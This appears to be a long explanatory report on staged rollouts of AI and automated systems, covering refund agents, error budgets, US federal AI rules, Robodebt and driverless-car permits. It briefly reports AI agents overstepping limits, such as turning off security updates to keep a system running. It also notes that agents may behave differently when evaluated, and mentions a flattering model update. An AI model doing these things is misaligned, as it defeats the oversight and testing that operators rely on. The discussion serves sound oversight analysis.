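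From then on, a rollback can't undo everything. The retailer can send new requests to staff within minutes and pay customers whom the agent wrongly refused, but it may never recover money from a fraudster. Other actions are even harder to reverse. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Before each stage, the retailer should list the actions it can't reverse and require a person's approval for them.

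In the last stage, the retailer changes one thing at a time. It might raise the agent's share of small refunds to 25 percent, then to 100 percent, and only then raise the refund limit to $200. If it raised both in the same week, it would not know which change had caused any extra errors.

### Canary releases and error budgets

Software engineers call the fourth stage a canary release, after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes how engineers send a small part of the traffic to the new version for a limited time and compare the results with those from the rest of the traffic, the control group. If the new version fails on 20 percent of requests and receives 5 percent of the traffic, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point.

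That protects customers, but it also makes the fault easy to miss on a chart of the whole service. Google therefore recommends measuring the two versions separately and side by side. Comparing the service before and after a change is riskier, since other things may have changed too. For example, an agent deployed on 1 January could look worse than it is because customers were returning Christmas presents.

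A canary also has to be large enough and last long enough to represent normal use, since some faults appear only at busy times. Google advises tracking no more than about a dozen measures, because each extra one can cause false alarms, and engineers who get too many false alarms may ignore the canary or turn it off.

An error budget sets how much failure a service may have before its team must stop changing it. It equals one minus the reliability target. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, gives the example of an online game that aims to answer 99.9 percent of requests successfully. If it receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, its budget is

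(1 − 0.999) × 1,000,000 = 1,000 errors

Once the game exceeds the number of errors its budget allows, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service meets its target again. The team must also investigate any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget. The chief technology officer settles disputes about the error count. The policy restricts changes because they cause roughly 70 percent of outages.

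Google Cloud (2018) notes that one bad day can use up a month's budget, and that a month-long freeze on releases may then be unacceptable in practice. It recommends at least slowing releases drastically. For an AI agent that spends money, a company should decide before the rollout whether it would accept a full stop, because the pressure to make an exception will be greatest just after a failure.

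The refund agent's target of 99 percent gives it a budget of 12 wrong decisions in 1,200. If it got a fifth of its decisions wrong, it would exceed the budget in about a day and a half. With a true error rate of 2 percent, it would fail more than 99 percent of trials. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 percent, as good as the staff, would still fail 42 percent of trials by chance. To pass reliably, the agent has to be clearly better than the target. With an error rate of 0.5 percent, it would fail less than 1 percent of trials.

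An error budget works less well for AI decisions than for ordinary software failures. A server records an error immediately when a web page fails to load, but when an AI agent wrongly refuses a refund, the log shows a completed request. The budget therefore counts only the errors that staff find by checking, and a retailer that stopped checking would appear to have plenty of budget left. A wrong payment of $5 also counts the same as one of $50, so the retailer needs separate limits for serious errors.

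### The advice of six cyber agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends a similar approach. The Directorate wrote this guidance with two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers five categories of risk:

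| Risk | An example from the guidance |
| --- | --- |
| Privilege | A purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, and an attacker who compromises one of its tools can approve payments |
| Design and configuration | A support agent checks permissions only at start-up, and an attacker moves from it to agents that handle billing and refunds |
| Behaviour | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
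| Structural | One agent produces false information, and other agents accept it as true |
| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs make it hard to find the cause |

The agencies recommend a phased deployment in which an agent gets more access and independence as evaluations justify it, and loses them after failures. The designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. High-impact actions always need approval, and the system should be able to return to an earlier version known to behave well.

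According to the guidance, agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, so good results on old requests in the retailer's first stage may not carry over to real ones. Staff still need to check the agent's live decisions, preferably without giving it any sign of which ones they will check.

The agencies describe how to increase an agent's independence, but they also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Refunds involve customers' money and personal data, so a cautious retailer might stop at the third stage, where the agent drafts decisions. The agencies also suggest considering simpler solutions. For example, a fixed rule that refunds every undamaged return under $10 might save much of the same work without an agent.

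The advice on staged rollouts doesn't specify how large the first stage should be, how long it should last or what error rate is acceptable. No single set of numbers would suit both a gym and a power station, but without any, a company can nominally follow the advice while rolling out AI as fast as it likes.

### How far companies let agents act

Many companies keep people in charge of the final decision. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reviews agents used by banks, utilities and other companies outside the technology industry. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, but people are responsible for the final analysis. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, and engineers review the results and decide. Lorica warns that most published results come from suppliers or from the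 companies themselves.

The technology publication VentureBeat surveys companies about a later stage of rollout, in which AI agents change live systems without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August 2026, 32 percent of respondents at companies with autonomous agents already allowed some such changes and another 24 percent were preparing to do so within a year. The combined share, 56 percent, was down from 75 percent in July. Over the same period, the share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

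The fall is weak evidence of a trend, though it may be real. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents. Each survey used a separate group of readers and panel members who had chosen to take part, and the August group included more people with the final say over AI purchases. The figure among those people also fell, from 88 to 61 percent, so the difference between the groups doesn't explain the fall. Oriserve's *When 66% of Enterprises Deploy AI Agents Without Human Review* gives VentureBeat's June figure as 66 percent, from 157 respondents. If the three surveys used the same base, the figure rose by 9 points and then fell by 19 within two months, faster than companies usually change their rules.

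According to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share of surveyed companies that fully trusted automated tests nearly tripled from June to July, while the rate at which agents passed tests and then failed customers stayed the same. In August, 61 percent of respondents whose companies tested AI before release reported at least one such failure in the previous year. This supports using intermediate stages between testing and full release, though the survey doesn't show how serious the failures were.

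For *The AI Production Paradox*, a larger survey, Sinch polled 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries. Among companies with AI agents in customer communications, 74 percent had at some point shut one down or rolled it back because of a "governance failure", according to Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026). The most common reason was a leak of personal or customer data, at 31 percent, followed by false statements or risk to the brand. Sinch has an interest in the result because it sells communications infrastructure and argues in *Early findings from 2,500+ enterprise leaders* that such infrastructure should provide many of the safety systems that engineers now build themselves.

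The 74 percent figure is hard to interpret because it includes every company that reported ever having a rollback, whether it withdrew one agent for an afternoon or abandoned ten. The survey doesn't report how many customers were affected or how long it took to discover the fault. If a company withdrew an agent after a day, when it had reached 5 percent of customers, that would show a staged rollout working well.

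Among companies that called their safeguards fully mature, the rollback rate was even higher, at 81 percent. Sinch thinks this is most likely because better monitoring reveals failures that other companies miss. These companies may also have run agents for longer, or on more channels, and so had more chances to fail. Of the respondents who felt confident about their readiness, 75 percent had experienced a rollback, almost the same as the overall figure, so a manager's confidence is a poor reason to let a rollout proceed.

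### Amazon adds "controlled friction"

Four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week in March 2026, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. One kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The *Financial Times* saw an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. It also saw a later version that omitted the reference. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that the company had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. He announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

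The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes the reset as a temporary measure for about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as those for orders and payments. The Decoder repeated a *Financial Times* claim that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

Amazon says reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied that AI caused an earlier outage at its cloud division, although The Stack reports that the division responded to the outage by requiring peer review for access to live systems.

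The reports support a narrower conclusion than many headlines did. Amazon temporarily slowed changes to important systems, but whether it singled out AI-assisted work is disputed. A rule covering only AI-written code would have missed the one incident that Amazon links to AI, because a person acted on the AI's bad advice. Slowing all changes to critical systems covers such cases and doesn't depend on engineers reporting when they used AI.

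### How stage gates fail

Usage targets can undermine a stage gate by rewarding people for expanding AI use before the checks are complete. While Amazon was dealing with the outages, it wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI every week, and a leaderboard ranked employees by how much they used it. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon said usage would not count in performance reviews, but that one employee described "so much pressure" to use the tools. 404 Media spoke to employees who had inflated their usage, including one who did so after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

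Amazon shut down the leaderboard in May, and the Miami Herald reports that the company switched to measuring how much AI-assisted code reaches live systems. The new measure is harder to inflate with pointless requests, but it doesn't include errors. If the retailer promised investors that the agent would handle 80 percent of refunds by December, the head of customer service would have a similar reason to move it to the next stage too early.

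A pilot on easy cases can also lead a company to widen a rollout too soon. Suppose the refund agent gets 0.5 percent of simple requests wrong and 6 percent of disputed ones, and a fifth of all requests are disputed. In a pilot on simple requests, the agent would appear to have half the staff's error rate. On the full mix, its error rate would be 1.6 percent, or 640 wrong decisions every four weeks compared with the staff's 400. Starting with low-risk requests is still sensible because it limits the harm. But while the agent handles those, the retailer should keep testing it on the harder ones without carrying out its decisions, to see how well it does on them before widening the rollout.

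Some gates fail because the people who notice a problem can't stop the rollout. OpenAI, for example, released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts. Under Thurgood's policy, exceeding the budget halts releases without anyone having to persuade others to stop. The refund agent needs a similar rule, and supervisors need to know that they won't be punished for a false alarm.

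Rollback also becomes impractical if a company cuts staff before the test ends. Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Roytburg points out that Amazon then needed more people to check changes, though nothing shows that the layoffs caused the outages. The retailer's 40 refund employees each decide 1,000 requests in four weeks. If the agent took over all 24,000 small refunds and the retailer dismissed 24 employees, the remaining 16 could not take the work back after a rollback. About 860 requests a day would go unanswered, so managers would be tempted to leave a faulty agent running. The retailer could instead move the 24 employees to work it can postpone, and have them decide some refunds each month to stay in practice.

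Finally, a supplier can replace the agent's model after the agent has passed every gate, much as CrowdStrike released its faulty file without a staged rollout. Google lists changes in the systems a service depends on among the causes of failures. The retailer can protect itself with a contract that fixes the model version or gives it enough notice to test the new model, first alongside staff and then on 5 percent of small refunds.

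If the supplier won't agree, the retailer can permanently assign a random 2 percent of requests to staff and recheck a sample of the agent's decisions every day. If the agent's error rate rises after an update while the staff's stays the same, a supervisor can stop the agent without waiting to learn what the supplier changed.

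## How rules pace AI adoption in government agencies

A company can drop stage gates it set for itself, but US federal agencies have less freedom because the White House sets a gate for them. In April 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent all agencies memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). He told them to adopt AI faster but also required checks on the uses that could do the most harm.

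### What M-25-21 requires

Much of the memo is about removing obstacles to AI adoption. It gave each agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer to promote AI, and gave the largest agencies 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to its use. Agencies must also share AI code and models so that they don't pay twice for the same work.

The checks apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Vought lists 15 uses that agencies must presume are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, forecasting crime, screening job applicants and deciding who qualifies for benefits.

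An agency must take seven precautions for each high-impact use. Before deployment, it must test the system and assess its likely effects in writing. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train the people who operate it and keep suitable human oversight. People affected by decisions made using the system must be able to get a human review and, where appropriate, to appeal. Users and the public must have a way to give feedback.

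For AI already in use, agencies had 365 days to document these precautions. After that, they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

### One gate and several ways around it

Suppose the benefits agency wants AI to draft its decisions. It can start a pilot in one office without completing all seven precautions if its chief AI officer certifies the pilot. It must complete them before using the system beyond the pilot. If the supplier later changes the model so much that the old tests become misleading, the agency must reassess the system and stop using it if it can't bring the risk under control.

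Vought sets no maximum error rate, no minimum number of test cases and no limit on growth, so once a system is cleared for use, the agency can expand it from one office to forty in a day. The agency itself judges whether the system performs well enough, and the independent reviewer also works for the agency.

Use can also grow without passing the gate at all:

| Route | Who approves it | What limits growth |
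| --- | --- | --- |
| Call the system a pilot | The chief AI officer | "Limited scale and duration", with no figures |
| Decide that the AI is not a principal basis for decisions | An agency official, in writing | Nothing specific |
| Waive one or more precautions | The chief AI officer, in writing, renewed every year | Only the precautions that remain |
| Use software that follows only rules written by people | Nobody, because the memo does not count it as AI | Nothing in the memo |

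National security systems also fall outside the memo. In June 2026 President Trump pressed national security agencies to adopt AI faster (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

A waiver is the hardest of these routes to use without being noticed. The officer must show that a precaution would raise the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. A decision that a system isn't high-impact must be explained in writing, but OMB sees the explanation only if it asks. Agencies must publish summaries of both the waivers and these decisions.

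### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 AI uses that agencies reported for 2025. Before the deadline, over 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed still lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

The trade publication FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results:

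| Agency | Response to the deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Veterans Affairs | Reported on the precautions for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported full compliance and listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Reported proper safeguards for its one high-impact use, but had not finished its independent review or monitoring plans |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
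| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for another |
| Energy | Relabelled two Copilot office tools as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Did not respond and had posted no updated inventory |

The deadline made some agencies act. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, and Veterans Affairs withdrew four. The systems that agencies relabelled are harder to judge. An office assistant such as Copilot may well not be a principal basis for any decision, but relabelling it also removes the agency's duty to test it.

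FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Energy Department had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos, though it didn't class the tool as high-impact. Agencies may have had little need for waivers because they could exempt a system from all seven precautions by changing its label.

Lack of time was not the main problem. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out that agencies had had two years to prepare, because the Biden administration had set similar requirements in March 2024.

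Homeland Security posted its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department's immigration enforcement agency, ICE, moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to "pilot" and deleted the entries on the tool's safeguards. Pilots are supposed to be small and short, and the tool had been operating since September 2025. The agency gave no reason for the change.

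The department also retired a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water and the "Hurricane Score", which ICE had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to evade immigration officers. It is unclear whether either tool failed a test, became obsolete or wasn't worth the paperwork. If the department dropped a useful rescue tool because of the paperwork, the rules did harm.

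In September a new directive gave Homeland Security's chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in the department's own AI policy, even its prohibitions. Waivers must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the reporting rules in M-25-21 should still apply to the seven precautions. The waivers have no expiry date, and critics quoted in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) object that the department's privacy and civil rights offices have no independent review of them.

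### When AI is "a principal basis"

How agencies interpret the phrase "a principal basis" largely determines how much of their AI must meet the requirements for high-impact uses. The Department of Health and Human Services classed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, compared with 59 percent at Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* One system it did not class as high-impact extracts details about the parents of migrant children separated from their families. The department had labelled the system safety-impacting a year earlier, but now reasoned that it only pulls data from notices.

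Agencies across the government presumed 110 AI uses to be high-impact and then decided they were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would cover many more systems, including some that hardly matter.

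Brookings matched AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85 percent of those previously flagged as affecting rights or safety still had the stricter label in 2025. Agencies downgraded 32 uses, more than half of them because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, encouraged a narrower reading of "high-impact" AI. It advised that AI used to evaluate applicants usually doesn't qualify, according to Alder (2026), *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. The office reasons that when an official independently reviews the evidence and the logic before adopting the AI's work, the official supplies the real basis for the decision.

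That reasoning is sound only while the official has time for the review. Suppose an AI system summarises and ranks 40 applicants, and an official spends 15 minutes checking each file. The checks take ten hours. With 400 applicants, they would take 100 hours. If the official reads only the 40 highest-ranked files, the AI has in effect rejected the other 360. Its output is now the principal basis for those decisions, although neither the software nor its label has changed. A chief AI officer may revisit a label at any time, but would first have to find out that the official was no longer checking every file.

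### What the inspectors general found

Some widely used AI tools never went through pre-deployment checks. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave its staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, for work that could involve patient information. The department's inspector general reviewed their use in clinical care from October 2025 to February 2026 and warned of a risk to patient safety in January, before finishing the review (VA OIG, 2026).

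The Department of Veterans Affairs had not treated its generative AI chat tools as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*, the department's AI leaders compared generative AI to a search engine and put quick access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. The department had a way to collect feedback and spot patterns of error for a separate tool that drafts clinical notes, which was still in a pilot, but not for the chat tools, which were already in wide use. It also had no way to identify the records that staff had written with AI, so if it discovered a fault, it could not easily find the affected patients. The department accepted the inspector general's recommendations, including evaluating the chat tools as high-impact.

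The Department of Agriculture, where Rojas called human review of AI untenable, also has an older rule that a senior official must authorise every computer system before it goes into operation. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had started without that authorisation. The inspectors picked eight uses that looked high-impact and found no documented reviews of whether they were.

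USDA OIG blamed a rollout that put adoption ahead of security and governance. The department missed the April deadline. It planned to introduce a rule on impact assessments by the end of September and, by the end of December, a process for checking systems before they join its network. It relied on staff to report their own AI use once a year, so the true number of uses may be higher than 82.

These audits are better evidence than the inventories because inspectors examined documents and interviewed staff instead of relying on what agencies reported. They also suggest that M-25-21's two aims conflict in practice. FedScoop quotes the Veterans Affairs inspector general's finding that the emphasis on reducing barriers "influenced oversight decisions". An official under pressure to pursue both aims can adopt a chat tool within a week, but the safeguards may take months.

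### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of a benefits agency automating quickly without adequate checks. From 2015 the Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people it had overpaid. According to the Australian magazine Information Age, the system divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income. If the estimate didn't match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

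Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefit. Her average over the year is $1,000 a fortnight, so the system applies that figure to her 13 fortnights on benefit and calculates $13,000 in unreported income.

The scheme started with a limited release. By the weeks before Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ, which draws on the final report of the Royal Commission into the scheme. The flaw was in the method, so the limited release already had it. Staff could probably have found it by comparing a few dozen debts with payslips.

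People noticed the problem with Robodebt's income averaging, but they couldn't stop the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal that hears welfare appeals rejected income averaging in numerous decisions. Victims, public servants and lawyers also complained. The scheme ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accuses ministers of dismissing or ignoring these concerns for almost five years. The statement came from the ministers' political opponents, but the tribunal decisions support its claim that there were warnings.

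About 526,000 people received debt notices, according to Information Age. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says the government raised $1.7 billion in debts against 443,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. It later refunded or waived debts and paid compensation, but more than half of those compensated received less than $300. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

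A slower rollout would have reduced the harm, but not enough. At 500 notices a week, the scheme would still have sent about 100,000 in four years. It needed a rule that halted new notices once tribunals had rejected the method a set number of times. The Royal Commission recommended a new legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear way for people to have decisions reviewed, according to The Standard.

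M-25-21 would not have applied to Robodebt, which divided annual income by 26. That is a rule written by people, and Vought excludes systems that only follow such rules from the definition of AI. Under the memo, a US agency would have to test a language model before using it to read payslips, but it could send automatic debt notices based on bad arithmetic without such a test. Other laws would still apply, as they did in Australia.

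### The cost of slow agencies

Slow agencies also do harm. The federal office that cares for unaccompanied migrant children receives hundreds of reports a day about the safety of children it has released. It has too few staff to review them and has a backlog, according to FedScoop. The office planned to use AI to extract the main facts from each report, and an earlier version of the plan also had AI recommend which reports to read first.

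Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 300 reports arrive each working day and staff can read 250. After 130 working days, about six months, 6,500 reports are waiting, and a new one waits 26 working days. If 2 percent of reports are urgent, 780 urgent ones arrive over the six months. An AI system that recognises 90 percent of them would let staff read 702 on the day they arrive. The other 78 would wait longer than before, because staff would read the flagged reports first.

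Delaying such a system for six months would therefore leave about 700 urgent reports in their original place in the queue. But releasing it untested would be reckless, since a system that recognised only 30 percent of urgent reports would push most of them further back. Staff could test it in a few days on old reports whose urgency they already know, and afterwards read a daily sample of the reports it hadn't flagged.

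Federal officials make a similar case for faster adoption. The personnel office argues in its memo that failing to adopt AI may be making hiring less efficient and lowering its quality, and the office's chief information officer called some agencies "overly cautious", as Alder reports. Eric Ueland of OMB has described a familiar complaint that buying and security procedures take so long that agencies end up with outdated technology. According to Brookings, a pilot an agency launches today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale.

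However, M-25-21's safeguards can explain only part of this slowness. Just 12 percent of reported uses are high-impact, and the other 88 percent can, and often do, spread without the seven precautions. In 2025 more than three quarters of the largest agencies gave at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to Ueland. Brookings traces many of the delays to other causes, such as slow hiring, old computer systems and a budget process that starts a year and a half before the money is available, all of which would remain if the safeguards were dropped.

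Letting low-risk uses proceed quickly and checking the rest is a sensible compromise, provided that the agency notices when staff start using a low-risk tool for riskier work. Veterans Affairs could safely have given everyone a chatbot for drafting emails, but it needed a separate check before clinicians used the same chatbot for patient care, and a way to find out if they were already doing so.

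Such checks take staff, which many agencies lack. Brookings found that since the start of 2025 the federal government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. The Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller agencies may struggle to build the safeguards that well-funded agencies can afford, even where their tools affect poor people most. An agency with two trained testers might clear the child-safety system in a week, but one with no testers has to leave the reports unread or trust the supplier's tests. OMB could shorten the wait by lending testers to agencies that have none.

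## What staged approval in transport and medicine shows

US federal agencies mostly decide for themselves whether their AI systems are ready for wider use. Makers of driverless cars and medicines have to convince an outside regulator, which can later withdraw its approval. Both fields have worked this way for years, so they offer evidence of which faults staged approval caught, which it missed and how long the faults took to find.

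### California's permits for driverless cars

In April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes three stages, which a company must complete in order. For ordinary cars they are:

| Stage | Who is in the car | What the company needs before moving on |
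| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing with a driver | A trained driver who can take over | 50,000 test miles |
| Driverless testing | No driver | Another 50,000 test miles |
| Deployment | The public | Nothing further, unless it changes the service |

The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Before deployment, the DMV has to find that the car poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that phrase, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), leaving much to the department's judgment. Robotaxi companies need separate permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

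A company with a deployment permit still needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation. The California DMV's draft rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, set the extra testing for such a change at 25,000 miles. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. Under M-25-21, no outside official has such powers over a federal agency's AI.

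The mileage requirement is a weak test. Human drivers in the United States have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 39 percent chance of completing 100,000 miles without a crash. A crash-free record over that distance would rule out only crash rates more than about 16 times the human rate. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

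### How many miles would show that a car is safe

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research institute RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Its first calculation assumes a car that never fails and uses the exact form of the rule of three. Human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher, the car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

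It takes far more driving to show that a car is better than people, because testers then have to tell two low rates apart.

| What testers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate 20 percent below the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

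The second row is for a car that really is 20 percent better, with enough testing to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The hundred cars would need about 500 years to show that improvement in deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety before release through test driving alone. They recommended simulations and other tests, then pilot studies, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

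Ten years later, one fleet has driven enough miles to allow a comparison with human drivers on injuries. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It counted 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than it would expect from human drivers, a reduction of 82 percent, which implies roughly 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. It also reported 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

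These are the company's own figures, but the difference is too large to be chance. We can conclude less from them about deaths alone, since human drivers would cause only about three over that distance. Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets, so the comparison doesn't show how safe its cars are on freeways. The company could collect this evidence only because regulators let it carry passengers on much weaker evidence. The 270 million miles are 2,700 times what California requires before deployment.

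### Faults that appeared after approval

California's best-known suspension involved Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet there, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

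On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise had described the first impact to officials but not the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to show officials the full video, but that a poor internet connection may have hidden the dragging.

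Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. The fleet's small size had limited how many people were exposed to the risk, but the regulator took three weeks to act, partly because it relied on the company's account of what had happened. Companies now have to report more to the DMV, including hard braking and cars that get stuck. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue notices for traffic violations by driverless cars, which gives the department a source of information besides the companies.

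Waymo's record shows another weakness of staged approval. A regulator may lift a restriction, or never impose one, because of a repair that doesn't work. Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. The company said it finished installing corrective software on 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Most of the reported violations came after that date. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, opened an inquiry into the repair almost a year later, on 6 November 2026.

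Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into closed construction zones, and in June it told the federal regulator about more than a dozen cases. It resumed them later that year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety".

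Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city and recalled its fleet, which Rivers (2026) puts at 4,488 cars in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a remedy in late November.

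The DMV acted within six days, before anyone was hurt, and suspended only passenger rides on freeways. Passengers can still take Waymo's cars on ordinary streets, where the cars have a good record, and trained staff continue testing on freeways. The mistake was to let freeway rides resume before anyone had shown that the May repair worked. To resume them again, Waymo now has to prove that its cars reliably recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles.

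A low average crash rate can hide a dangerous fault. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* treats a reduction in total harm as only the starting point for judging safety. Waymo's cars can prevent hundreds of injuries and still have a fault that endangers children getting off a bus.

### The lives lost by waiting

Stricter tests would also cost lives if they kept safer cars off the road. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared selling self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term under any of the conditions they tried, and in some it cost more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two of the 500 scenarios:

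| | Early release | Late release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First year on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale | 10 percent better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80 percent of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

One assumption behind this result is that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. In the early scenario, they are 90 percent safer than human drivers by 2035. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that even cars slightly worse than human drivers might save more lives in the end, if developers used the early crashes to improve them quickly. If cars improved just as fast through simulation and small test fleets, there would be much less reason to sell them early.

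The scenarios are also not forecasts, because *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lets the user choose how fast the cars spread and improve. Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving company at the time. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.

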